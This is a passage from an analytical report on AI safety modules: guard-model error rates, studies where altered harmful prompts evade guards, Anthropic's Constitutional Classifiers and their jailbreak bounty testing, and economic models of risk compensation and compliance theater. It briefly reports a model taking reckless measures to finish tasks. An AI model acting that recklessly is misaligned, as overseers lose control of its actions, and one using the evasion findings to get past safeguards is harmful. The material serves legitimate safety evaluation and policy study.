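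False positives also depend heavily on the topic. WildGuard flagged under 1% of harmless finance requests but 38% of harmless examples modelled on Instagram. LlamaGuard 3 8B flagged 3% of Young's harmless prompts, which ask about things like birthday parties and slow internet connections. On the finance data, it flagged 39% to 57% of the harmless requests, which cover the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones. Most of the shop's messages are like the birthday question, so the 3% figure is a better guide for the shop, while a bank's fraud team should expect a rate closer to the one on the finance data.

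Kang and colleagues also took harmful examples that five of the strongest guards had all caught and altered them to help them evade detection. The altered versions got past WildGuard 20% of the time on average and past Granite Guardian 5B 93% of the time. WildGuard is free, so a low price doesn't have to mean a weak guard.

Both studies have limits. Young's prompts are all single messages in English. AI models wrote most of the *POLY-GUARD* examples, and real fraudsters may write differently. Virtue AI, an AI security company that employs two of the paper's authors, partly funded the research and may gain from results that make existing guards look weak. Both studies date from 2025, and vendors have released new versions since. The studies are better evidence of how much guards vary than of which one to buy today.

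### The best case for an add-on

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the strongest published example of an add-on that withstands determined attackers. They are guard models that detect requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. Language models turn the list into many training examples, so Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the list and training again.

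Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two versions of their classifiers. The first was a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They extracted some harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

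One reported attack at first seemed to have succeeded, because a bug let attackers see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer. The failure was in the software around the classifier, which is the kind of accident that Leveson's account of system safety predicts.

With the second version, which was meant for real use, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in a held-out test, compared with 14% for the model alone. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews how AI companies screen their traffic, reports the same result as a success rate, with the share of 10,000 AI-written attempts that succeeded falling from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 in every 10,000 requests. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

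The 3,000 hours of attack were on the prototype, and the low rate of false refusals belongs to the second version. Sharma and colleagues keep the two results apart, but a buyer reading a summary might conclude that a system with few false refusals withstood the long attack.

#### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its safety classifiers need. The 2025 system checked the user's message and the model's answer separately, and attackers had found ways to make each look innocent on its own. The new classifier reads the two together, which is safer but takes more compute, so Anthropic added a lighter first check and sent only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

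In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal calculations. Like Apple's adapter, it needs little extra computing because it reuses the main model's work. In the paper's example, a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 20,000 times as much computing per token as the probe. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic on to the second classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

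| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious holes found per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads message and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then the expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then the expensive classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

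If the 2025 design adds 23.7% to the cost of computing, the final one should add about 0.8%. That fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, which *Exstill* quotes. The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes any queries that deserved refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design.

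Attackers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the old design's rate, testers would have expected three or four, but one is too few to rank the final system reliably above the two before it.

Herley's point about failed attacks applies here too. Attackers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions. Most modules get much less outside testing than this. But Anthropic chose the questions, paid the bounty programme's attackers and designed the grading,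 so the testing was not fully independent.

The classifiers may help even when they fail to block an attack, because attackers have to make their requests so convoluted that the model's answers get worse. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attackers' methods, its score fell to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between those two scores is a concern, because somebody might find a method that barely lowers the model's score.

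### Developer-built and third-party modules

Anthropic's system stopped over 95% of held-out attacks, while Qwen3Guard got about a third of Young's new prompts right, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. Anthropic tested a model and its classifiers together, so refusals by the model itself count as successes. Young tested guards alone, and a model behind one of them would have refused some of the prompts the guard missed.

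Anthropic's classifiers also have a narrower task than general guards, which have to cover dozens of kinds of harm for customers who disagree about what counts. The classifiers cover a few kinds of weapon, and Anthropic can decide exactly what to block. Fable 5's broader safeguards intervened in up to 5% of sessions at launch. That isn't directly comparable with the classifiers' refusal rate of 0.05% of queries, but it suggests that this low rate depends partly on the narrow subject.

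The 2026 experiments suggest that a developer's access to the model's internals makes protection much cheaper and somewhat better. The two-stage version without the probe reads only text, so an outside vendor could in principle build something similar. It did about as well against human attackers as the more expensive single classifier, and on the figures above it would add around 7% to the cost of computing. Adding the probe brought that below 1%. On about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, the probe and the text classifier together also missed fewer attacks than either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. A good text-only guard still looks possible for a vendor with enough money and enough examples of real attacks.

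A fair comparison would run both kinds of module in front of the same model, on the same new prompts, with the same false positive rate. Young left out commercial services, including Anthropic's classifiers, because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. So far, the evidence shows that an add-on can work well in a narrow area when its builder also controls the model. It doesn't show whether a guard that a business can buy works as well.

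### Harm with and without a module

All of these studies counted flagged prompts instead of measuring whether a module prevented harm, which is harder. A blocked request therefore counts as a success even if the user rewords it or asks another company's model a minute later, and missing a request from someone who was only curious counts as a failure.

For ordinary harms, a deployer could measure directly how much a filter prevents. The shop could run its filter on a random half of its chats for three months, then count the leaked addresses and mistaken refunds in each half. If there were 40 per million chats without the filter and 25 with it, the filter would have prevented 37.5% of that harm. The earlier example with 600 companies assumed that a cheap filter prevents 40%, but no published test of these guards shows whether the true figure is nearer 60% or 4%.

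It is much harder to measure whether safeguards prevent weapons attacks. Attacks are so rare that comparing users with and without safeguards would probably show none in either group, and nobody should switch off the safeguards for half the users to run that test. Anthropic's month of real traffic shows how often its classifiers would have intervened, but it is unknown what the people who sent those queries went on to do, with or without an answer.

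## Whether cheaper safety leads developers to take more risk

Suppose the online shop's chatbot gets 1% of refunds wrong, so the manager lets it handle only 1,000 a month and gives the rest to staff. The chatbot makes about ten mistakes a month. The shop then buys an action check that halves the error rate. Mistakes should fall to about five, but the manager may decide that a safer chatbot can handle 2,000 refunds a month. The shop would then spend less on wages but still have about ten mistakes a month.

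Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective measure has made each risky act safer. One way to measure it is the offset, the share of the expected benefit that the change in behaviour uses up:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction if nobody had changed their behaviour)

The shop's offset is 100%. Above 100%, the protective measure does net harm. The earlier calculation with 600 companies assumed an offset of zero. If a filter prevents 40% of the harm from each task, a company would have to run 67% more tasks, or tasks that were 67% riskier, to return total harm to its original level.

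### Seat belts, airbags and helmets

The argument about how much extra risk-taking offsets safety gains began with cars. In 1966 the United States introduced its first vehicle safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. He argued that some drivers would have wanted safer cars anyway, and that others responded to the devices by driving less carefully. A seat belt makes speeding less dangerous for the driver but does not protect pedestrians. Peltzman's figures fit this account, showing fewer deaths among people in cars, more among pedestrians, and more nonfatal accidents.

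In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the study "a primitive piece of work". He still defends the theory and says critics accept it too, but disagree about how large the response is in particular cases.

Most later estimates of the offset are smaller than Peltzman's. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) cited other researchers' findings that belts and vehicle standards substantially reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offsetting. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) did find some, but the direct benefits of the devices seemed to "swamp" it. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought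 the offset was large enough to matter, although their estimates were imprecise.

Mandatory seat belt laws offer a better test, because American states adopted them in different years. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths by much less than the government had estimated, but found no significant evidence that drivers had become more reckless. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. If drivers had responded by speeding, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. The main estimates show no such rise, though a few alternative versions of the analysis do.

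The evidence on airbags is less clear. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among 1,307 drivers in Washington State. The paper suggests that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips. But the data included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The best estimate was that airbags cut such accidents by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so anything from a 69% fall to a 29% rise is compatible with the data. The paper compares the 20% with an engineering forecast of up to 40% and infers a large offset. Earlier, however, it gives 40% as the forecast for deaths and 20% as the forecast for injuries, and the injury forecast matches its estimate.

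Their finding that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy the devices matters more for AI. If careful companies are also more likely to buy guardrails, a simple comparison of companies with and without them will make the guardrails look more effective than they are.

Research on bicycle helmets mostly counts against risk compensation. Of the 23 studies reviewed in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019), 18 did not support it, three had mixed results and two supported it. Some people may respond more than others, though. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched Israeli speeding tickets to records of 2.6 million cars. Its estimates imply that car models with systems that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian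 got roughly 11–14% more speeding tickets than otherwise similar models. The association held only for models whose drivers collected many parking tickets. Since the data describe car models and not individual drivers, people who like to speed may have been more likely to buy models with these systems.

The road studies suggest that drivers offset part, often a small part, of the benefit of safety measures by taking more risk. AI companies could offset more of it because much of the harm from an AI system falls on other people, whereas a reckless driver can also be hurt in a crash. An AI company may also lose customers to a faster rival, while a driver gains little from being faster than other cars.

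### How competition can use up a safety gain

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always make AI systems safer. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed the model behind the app. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns how to use it, but a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

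In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance it can get at each level of safety. A company that accepts a higher chance of disaster can expect a more capable system if no disaster happens. When a safety breakthrough shifts the curve, a company can keep the same performance and be safer, or keep the same risk and build a more capable system. A company that keeps the same performance falls behind if its rivals build more capable systems, so the companies may all use the breakthrough to improve performance rather than safety.

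Companies can't keep trading safety gains for performance without limit. Further performance is prohibitively expensive at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, so a safety gain there lowers risk instead. A small improvement in safety may therefore leave total safety unchanged, while a larger one pushes companies up to the boundary and starts to help.

Small safety improvements therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary and can't go much further. A more cautious company has been holding back, and safer technology gives it a reason to take more risk. The online shop is probably close to a boundary too, since it can't make its chatbot more capable than the best model it can rent. That supports the adoption argument for cheap modules, although the shop can still take more risk by letting the chatbot handle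 more refunds.

### An illustration with numbers

The following illustration is much simpler than Trager and colleagues' model, and its numbers are invented. A developer chooses a level of performance, *p*. The chance of disaster is *kp*, where *k* is the risk that each unit of performance adds. The developer earns *p* if nothing goes wrong and nothing if there is a disaster, so it chooses *p* to maximize

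*p* × (1 − *kp*)

The developer maximizes expected earnings by choosing performance *p* = 1/(2*k*), which makes the chance of disaster *kp* equal to 1/2 whatever *k* is. At *k* = 0.5, the developer chooses a performance of 1. If a safety module cuts *k* to 0.25, the developer doubles performance to 2 and the risk stays at 1/2. All of the module's benefit goes into performance, and the developer's expected earnings double from 0.5 to 1.

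| Situation | Performance chosen | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No module (*k* = 0.5) | 1 | 50% |
| Module halves *k* | 2 | 50% |
| Module halves *k*, but performance can't exceed 1.2 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Module halves *k* up to a performance of 1 and does nothing beyond it | 1 | 25% |
| Developer thinks the module halves *k*, but it cuts *k* by only a quarter | 2 | 75% |
| Developer thinks the module halves *k*, but it does nothing | 2 | 100% |

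In the third row, the developer would prefer 2, but a performance boundary limits it to 1.2, where the risk is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30.

The fourth row assumes the developer knows the module fails on more capable systems. Going beyond 1 would then bring back the old risk, so the developer stays at 1 and keeps the whole safety gain.

The last two rows are the most worrying, given how hard it is to judge a module's quality. In the fifth row, the module would have cut the risk from 50% to 37.5% if the developer had changed nothing. Instead, the risk rises to 75% because the developer expected more from the module than it delivered.

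Competition can give the same result even when the companies gain nothing from it. Suppose two developers split a market in proportion to their performance, and each loses its share if its own system causes a disaster. With *q* as the rival's performance, each maximizes

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *kp*)

When neither developer can do better by changing its choice alone, each accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster, again whatever *k* is. Halving *k* from 0.5 to 0.25 leads both to double their performance, from 2/3 to 4/3, so each still has half the market and faces the same risk. If both had stayed at 2/3, each would have kept half the market at a risk of only one in six. But either could then have earned more by raising its performance while the other stayed at 2/3.

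#### Can total risk go up?

Modeling Cooperation says that a safety improvement can raise total risk in some versions of the model, but calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for who wins the race. Both conditions are restrictive. For example, a filter trained on today's chatbots may not work on a far more capable agent.

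A variation on the single-developer illustration shows why the first condition matters. Suppose the developer also has an existing business worth 1, which a disaster would destroy. It now maximizes (1 + *p*) × (1 − *kp*). At *k* = 0.5, it cautiously chooses a performance of 0.5, which carries a 25% risk. If a module halves *k* at every level of performance, the developer chooses a performance of 1.5, and the risk rises to 37.5%. If the module halved *k* only up to a performance of 0.5, the developer would stay there, and the risk would fall to 12.5%.

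Neither of Modeling Cooperation's conditions covers a developer that overestimates how well its module works, as happens in the last two rows of the table. Overconfidence therefore seems more likely than accurate calculation to increase risk overall, especially since vendors have a reason to encourage it.

The tradeoff model assumes that companies can trade safety gains for better performance and that they want to. If a safeguard got much better and companies kept the same release dates, permissions and human checks, that would be evidence against the model. If use grew but total harm still fell, that would be evidence only against the claim that extra risk-taking cancels the whole safety gain.

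### Cheaper computing

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a related model of what happens when computing power gets cheaper. Competing developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Performance helps a developer win the race, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

Whether cheaper computing makes identical developers less safe depends on three numbers: α is how quickly safety improves with the computing used for it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety falls if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and every developer doubles the computing it uses for safety and for performance. If θ is 2, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to 1 (90%) to about 6.4 to 1 (86%). If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 10.7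 to 1 (91%).

A small subsidy to a single developer may reduce safety, while a very large one can increase it by putting that developer so far ahead that it can be careful without much risk of losing. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, so they are regularities rather than proven results. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that developers care about performance only as a way to win.

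Companies can use chips, but not bolt-on modules such as jailbreak filters, to train bigger AI models. Cheap modules should therefore be less likely to backfire than cheap computing, though they can still free up money for a company to spend on performance. To test the model, researchers would need to check whether safety per system falls after computing gets cheaper, and whether it falls most where capable systems are hardest to make safe. If safety rose even there, that would be evidence against the model.

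### When a weak rule makes the developer do less

In the models discussed so far, one company both takes the risk and pays for the protection. But a deployer that buys a module is usually protecting an AI model that somebody else trained, and the developer may respond by doing less safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety rule can cause this.

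In the simplest version of the game, the developer builds a model with some level of safety. The deployer can then add more, for example by installing a module. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer's model, the deployer's finished product, or both.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, the companies split it equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of its own contribution. Then:

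developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's contribution)²

deployer's profit = ½ × final safety − (deployer's contribution)²

Without rules, each company adds safety until adding a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at 0.25. The final level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 0.4, which is below its current level of 0.5. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.4 even if it starts with an unsafe model. If the developer supplies no safety, it saves its costs and earns half of 0.4, or 0.20, which is more than 0.1875. The deployer then has to add all 0.4. Its profit falls to 0.04, but that is still better than leaving the market. The rule has lowered the final level of safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

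| Floor on developer | Floor on deployer | Developer supplies | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| none | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| none | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
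| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the rule backfires only if the deployer's floor is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above it, the rule raises safety, but at 0.6 the deployer does nearly all the safety work and makes no profit. Adding a floor of 0.25 for the developer stops it from cutting back and restores the final safety level of 0.5.

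Stricter floors on both companies can leave both better off, as in the last row. Each would like the other to contribute more, but without a rule neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask to be regulated.

The equal split is a simplification. In the paper, the companies bargain over their shares after the regulator announces the floors. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak floor on the deployer backfires. A wider range of floors backfires when the developer has more bargaining power. If it takes 80% of the revenue, floors from about 0.30 to 0.5 backfire, whereas if it takes 20%, only those from 0.45 to 0.5 do. They also simulate a version with performance as well as safety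 and three deployers in different fields. In one example, a floor on deployers alone lowers safety in two of the three fields.

#### What cheap modules do in this game

In the game, cheaper modules alone don't make the developer cut back on safety. If better modules halve the deployer's costs, the deployer adds 0.5, the developer still supplies 0.25, and the final safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The floor of 0.4 becomes harmless, because the deployer would add more than that even to a model with no safety. A rule now backfires if it sets the floor between 0.625 and 0.75. On this account, the danger is a low legal minimum that deployers can meet with modules, not the price of the modules.

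That conclusion depends on some strong assumptions. The game assumes that customers pay more for every extra bit of safety, which requires them to see it, and buyers of guard models often can't. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and strictly enforces its floors. Finally, it treats safety from the developer and the deployer as interchangeable, so that a filter can make up for any amount of missing training, but the accidents Leveson describes suggest otherwise. If a filter can't replace some of the developer's work, a developer that cuts that work does more damage than the game predicts, but it also has more to lose, since its revenue depends on the final product.

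The paper contains theory and simulations but no data from companies. A direct test would send the same harmful requests to each developer's models, with all outside filters removed, before and after a rule that applied only to deployers. If the rule was weak enough that the game predicted developers would cut back on safety, but the models refused just as often afterwards, the result would be evidence against the game. The test would need several developers, because models change between releases for many other reasons.

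### What AI companies have done

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 is the clearest example of a company doing something riskier because its safeguards had improved. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* that Anthropic had at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available in June 2026, and said in its launch post that it had been improving the safeguards for months and that they were "now robust enough for a general release".

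This is how risk compensation begins, but it doesn't show how large the offset is. The risk of public misuse of this model rose from zero, because the public previously had no access to it. Whether the safeguards raised total risk depends on what would have happened without them. If Anthropic would have kept the model private, the safeguards made possible both a new risk and the useful work people do with the model. If competition would have forced a release anyway, with weaker protection, the safeguards reduced the risk.

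A second example is how much freedom a company gives its own models. Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, unusually reliable and well behaved. According to a post on the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company therefore used it for a wide range of work, often with more tools and permissions and less human oversight than earlier models had. In rare cases, the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

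Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the company's explanation, which compares the model to a mountain guide. A skilled, careful guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice can, because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs.

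If that assessment is right, total risk rose even though the model behaved better. But Anthropic's risk report also describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any earlier model, especially at software engineering and cybersecurity. Because it could do more, people may have given it more freedom, and its mistakes could do more damage. The improvement in behaviour also came from the model itself, whereas a bolt-on module leaves the model unchanged.

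Comparing how customers use Fable and Mythos 5.1 is one way to separate the two causes, because only their safeguards differ. If customers with access to both let Fable run longer without a human check, or gave it wider permissions on similar tasks, that would suggest risk compensation. Treating the two alike would be evidence against it. However, the safeguards mostly concern misuse, so customers may not see them as a reason to trust the model with more autonomy.

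It is harder to say whether developers are at the performance boundary. A filter doesn't give a developer more chips or better ideas for training, so the developers of the most capable models may have little room to use cheaper safety to make those models more capable. They have much more freedom in how they deploy a finished model. A company can widen access, remove an approval step or let an agent run overnight without buying more chips. Jensen and colleagues draw a similar distinction with a self-driving car, which its maker can enable only on highways or also on city streets. If AI companies do respond to better safeguards by taking more risk, the change will probably show up first in release dates and permissions.

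*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. If companies behave similarly, a developer that is trying to catch up is the most likely to cancel out a module's benefit by taking more risk. However, the participants were playing a simplified game and did not have to answer to a board, a legal department or customers who could sue.

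The level of danger could also affect whether firms race at all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A safeguard that reduced the shared risk, or only appeared to, might therefore remove their reason to slow down. One sign of this would be if a developer that had paused or delayed a system for safety reasons sped up again after a new safeguard arrived, and its rivals followed.

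## When the buyer is not the one harmed, and proof of compliance sells

In the models of competing developers, a company that caused a disaster lost its own revenue, but everyday harm from AI often falls on somebody else. If the online shop's chatbot gives a customer's address to a stranger, the customer bears most of the harm, even though the shop chose and paid for the filter. The shop may still want a filter because a business partner or an auditor has asked for proof that it has one, and a vendor can provide that proof even if the filter doesn't prevent much harm.

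### Who paid for cash machine fraud

Ross Anderson, who applied the lemons argument to security products, also compared how different countries settled disputes over cash machines. In the United States, if a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and fraud eventually became widespread. US banks had much less fraud while spending less on security.

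According to Anderson, US banks had to pay for fraud and spent less on preventing it than banks elsewhere, but they spent the money more effectively. This is plausible, because a bank that has to refund a disputed withdrawal has a reason to find out how it happened, while a bank that can blame the customer doesn't. The evidence is thin, since it covers only four countries, whose banks presumably differed in other ways, and Anderson's essay gives no figures for spending or losses. But it is a good reason not to judge a company's safety by the size of its safety budget.

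The shop's customers may be in much the same position as British bank customers were. Suppose a scammer phones a customer and knows what they ordered and where they live. The customer suspects the chatbot leaked the details, but the shop holds the chat logs and the filter's records. If the customer has to prove the leak, they will probably fail, and the shop won't count the leak among the filter's misses.

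Anderson's general rule is to expect problems when the party that could protect a system isn't the party that suffers if the protection fails. Another of his examples is medical payment systems that insurers pay for, which fail to protect patients' privacy when the insurer wants information about the patients.

#### A hundred dollars or one

Some failures hurt people who have no dealings with the buyer. In early 2000, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that a user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own computer, but probably wouldn't spend even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft. The figures are illustrative, not survey results.

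A guard model often protects both the buyer and other people. In a shop's chatbot, for example, it may block insults to customers, which the shop cares about, and scam emails to strangers, which cost the shop very little. If a vendor spends a month improving scam detection, the shop has little reason to pay more for the model. Vendors therefore probably put most of their effort into preventing failures that embarrass the buyer or cost it money, and into increasing speed and reducing false positives, which the buyer notices every day.

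Varian proposed making network operators pay for such attacks when the traffic came from their networks. The operators could then press their users to install protective software, or include it in the subscription. A rough equivalent for AI would be to make the cloud company that hosts a model pay part of the cost when the model is misused. Cloud companies already sell filters and could turn them on by default. But a host knows less than the shop about which requests are normal there, so it might block too much.

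### A filter that works against a filter that passes

Suppose the shop's chatbot would cause $200,000 of harm a year without a filter, of which $20,000 falls on the shop and the rest on customers and strangers. One vendor sells an effective filter that prevents 60% of the total harm for $15,000 a year. Another sells a weak filter that prevents 10% for $3,000 and includes a report that satisfies auditors. A large online marketplace will list the shop's goods only if an auditor has approved the chatbot, and the listing would bring the shop $30,000 a year in profit.

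| | Effective filter, no report | Weak filter with report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm prevented, to everyone | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm prevented, to the shop | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit from the marketplace listing | $0 | $30,000 |
| Price | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| **Shop's net gain** | **−$3,000** | **$29,000** |

The shop buys the weak filter. It would be better off with no filter than with the effective one, even though the effective filter prevents harm worth eight times its cost.

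Even if the effective filter came with the same report, the shop would still choose the weak one, because it would gain $27,000 from the effective filter, $2,000 less than from the weak one. The shop has no reason to pay extra for the effective filter if both get the same audit result.

Making the shop bear more of the harm would help. The effective filter prevents an extra 50% of the harm and costs an extra $12,000. If *s* is the share of the harm that falls on the shop and both filters come with a report, the shop prefers the effective one when

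0.5 × *s* × $200,000 > $12,000

which means that *s* has to be above 12%, compared with 10% now. But if only the weak filter has a report, the right-hand side also includes the $30,000 from the listing, and *s* has to be above 42%. So a poor audit can cancel out a large increase in liability.

A good audit would have the opposite effect. If only the effective filter could pass, the shop would gain $27,000 by buying it and lose $1,000 by buying the weak one, so it would choose the effective filter even though it would still bear only 10% of the harm. These numbers are invented, but they show why demand for proof isn't bad in itself. When a weak product can pass as easily as a good one, that demand leads to compliance theater, meaning measures that produce evidence of compliance without the protection the rule was meant to secure.

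### When the vendor pays the examiner

Whether a weak product can pass depends partly on who pays for the test. Under the Orange Book, the US government's early standard for secure computer systems, the government evaluated products itself and relied on the results, so a lenient evaluation would have hurt the government. The European equivalent, ITSEC, made vendors pay for the evaluation of their own products, a change Anderson calls "a pernicious innovation". The later international standard, the Common Criteria, kept that arrangement.

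A vendor that pays can look for the evaluator that will ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. This can weaken certificates even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose half of all guard models are good and half are bad, and each of five laboratories passes 90% of good guards and 20% of bad ones. If every vendor gets one attempt, about 82% of certified guards are good. Now suppose a vendor can try all five laboratories in turn and keep its failures secret. If the laboratories' mistakes are unrelated, a bad guard passes somewhere with probability

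1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Almost every good guard also passes at some laboratory, so only about 60% of certified guards are good, even though no laboratory has lowered its standards. In practice, vendors would also learn which laboratory is easiest, and laboratories would notice which competitor was getting the work.

The designers of the Common Criteria system saw this risk. Evaluators needed a licence, and the fear of losing it was supposed to keep them strict, but Anderson doubted that it did. The system had not performed satisfactorily in any of the roughly half a dozen disputed cases he had been involved in. The evaluators seemed to have given their paying customers what they wanted, even against the interests of the people who would use the product. He thought a lack of penalties for bad evaluators probably contributed. But his account dates from 2001, and disputed cases are weak evidence about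 the average evaluation because a case usually becomes disputed when something has gone wrong.

#### How a certificate can hurt the user

Certifying a product can also leave its users worse off. Anderson's example is a digital signature product. Suppose somebody forges a user's signature and tries to hold the user to a contract. If nobody had evaluated the product, the user could ask a court to make the vendor hand over its full documentation so that an expert could look for the flaw. The court may be much less willing to order this if the product has a certificate.

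Anderson doesn't cite a case in which this happened, so it is a prediction about how courts would behave. But it fits AI products uncomfortably well. Someone who thinks an AI hiring assistant discriminated against them needs records of how it treated other applicants. The employer could answer that an accredited firm had tested the assistant for bias, and a busy judge might accept that.

Certificates may attract the wrong vendors. According to Anderson, the vendors keenest on the Common Criteria sell products meant to shift liability, satisfy due diligence or impress naive users. He adds that a cynic might attribute their enthusiasm to certification's effect on court cases.

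Trust seals on websites could have the same problem. Suppose there are 100 careful websites and 100 careless ones, and anyone can buy a seal after a superficial check. Most careful sites already have a good reputation, so only 20 buy a seal. Careless sites need the reassurance more, and 60 buy one. Then 75% of the sites with a seal are careless, compared with 33% of the sites without one, so a visitor who looks for the seal is more likely to choose a careless site. A seal on an AI product would carry the same risk if it was easy to get and mattered most to vendors that buyers had no other reason to trust.

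### The widget that promised to fix any website

The closest precedent for a bolt-on module sold as compliance is probably the accessibility overlay, a plug-in meant to make a website usable by disabled people by adjusting its pages automatically. A blind shopper, for example, may use a screen reader, software that reads web pages aloud, but it works badly if the site's owner hasn't labelled the buttons and pictures. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are detailed technical criteria for avoiding such barriers. Repairing a large site takes work, and an overlay is supposed to spare the owner that work.

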